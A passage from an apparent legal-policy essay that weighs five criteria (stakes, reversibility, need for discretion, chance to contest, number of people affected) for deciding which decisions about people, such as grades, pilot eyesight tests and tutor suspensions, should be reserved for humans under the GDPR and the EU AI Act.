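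The American laws give the student very little protection. California's privacy rules don't cover most schools, and Colorado's law would probably apply only if the student lost a scholarship or a place on a course because of the mark.

A more careful teacher might ask the chatbot only for comments, read them alongside the essay and then choose a mark. Article 22 would then not apply, but the AI Act still might, since the Commission regards a learning assistant as high-risk when its reports are meant to inform the teacher's final grades.

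### Five criteria for drawing the line

The Commission sorts software by the task it does. People choosing which decisions to reserve for humans often look at the decision itself: how much is at stake, whether anyone can reverse it, whether it needs discretion, whether the person affected can contest it, and how many people one system judges. All five criteria have some support in the laws and arguments already described. Used alone, each one reserves for humans some decisions that a machine could reasonably make and leaves to machines others that they should not make.

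One criterion is the stakes, which the GDPR uses when it limits Article 22 to decisions with significant effects. But in one of the European Commission's high-risk examples, a system tests whether would-be pilots see and react well enough to fly passengers. A career depends on the result, yet an examiner's general impression of someone's eyesight would be a poor substitute for measuring it. The criterion also misses harm that builds up slowly. In another example, a law firm's software allocates work to junior lawyers according to their billing hours and how fast they answer emails. No single allocation matters much, but after three years the lawyers who received only routine work have nothing to show a promotion committee.

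**Reversibility.** A ban on irreversible decisions by machine would stop software from turning away a would-be courtroom lawyer who is not on the official register, because a firm cannot easily undo a rejection once it has hired someone else. The firm could not have given that person the work anyway. The ban would also allow decisions whose harm remains after people reverse them. On the tutoring platform in the Commission's examples, ratings below 4 out of 5 lead first to a month's suspension. The platform can restore the account, but by then the tutor has lost a month's income and many students have probably found someone else. The Commission says that long or frequent suspensions may have effects similar to ending the contract.

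**Need for discretion.** This criterion comes closest to the idea of an evaluative decision, and to Huq's view that machines should not decide where there is nothing well defined to predict. It covers too much, because harmless advice also needs discretion. Telling a student that the third paragraph of a draft is unconvincing takes judgement, and the student is free to disagree. The criterion also misses decisions made by fixed rules, such as the tutoring platform's suspensions. Anyone can apply the platform's rule about ratings without discretion, because the platform removed the discretion when it wrote the rule. A tutor whose ratings fell because a few teenagers resented being told to do their homework gets the same suspension as a tutor who did not turn up. If the law reserved only discretionary decisions for people, an employer could avoid it by making its rules more rigid.

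**Chance to contest.** One could let machines decide whatever people can effectively challenge. Taken strictly, this would forbid software from scheduling job interviews, because hardly any employer has a procedure for appealing interview times. The harder problem is to tell whether a challenge is effective. In the Commission's example of a ride-hailing company, software adjusts each driver's pay according to passengers' ratings and the time taken for each trip. Drivers can appeal, which appears to satisfy the criterion, but appeals rarely change anything.

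People also can't use a right to contest a decision if they don't know it was made. The Commission includes software that chooses which social media users see a job advertisement, partly based on their age and education. People the software passes over receive no rejection that would prompt them to complain. Only an outsider who compared the people who saw the advertisement with those who didn't could discover the pattern.

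**Number of people.** A biased program can harm applicants across a whole industry, as the pymetrics records suggest, while a biased manager may harm only one department. But a tool that correctly averages marks for half a million students is no more dangerous than one that does so for 30, and it is easier to test. Software can also do serious harm to a single person, as when a family firm lets it choose which of its six employees to dismiss.

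It is not obvious what a limit on numbers should count. A teacher might use a chatbot to judge 30 students. If 5,000 other teachers do the same with the same model, it judges about 150,000 students, all subject to the same errors. Each school would look harmless under the limit, and the provider might not know about the other schools.

Combining the criteria reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the law reserves a decision for people only when it has high stakes and needs discretion, the pilots' eyesight test can stay automatic, which seems right. But the tutors' suspensions can stay automatic too, because the rule about ratings needs no discretion. If either criterion is enough, people must decide on the suspensions, but they must also take over the eyesight test and every comment on a draft essay.

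The eyesight test and the suspension rule could get the same answer on all five criteria. Both can end a career, both apply a fixed threshold, and both could come with the same rights of appeal and cover the same number of people. But the eyesight test measures something a pilot needs, while student ratings are only a stand-in for good teaching. A person who checked a tutor's low ratings might well find them misleading, so the check is worthwhile, whereas an examiner who looked into a failed eye test would usually find that the candidate could not see the chart. This distinction also has borderline cases, since the pilots' test measures reaction speed too, which is partly a stand-in for how a candidate would behave in an emergency.
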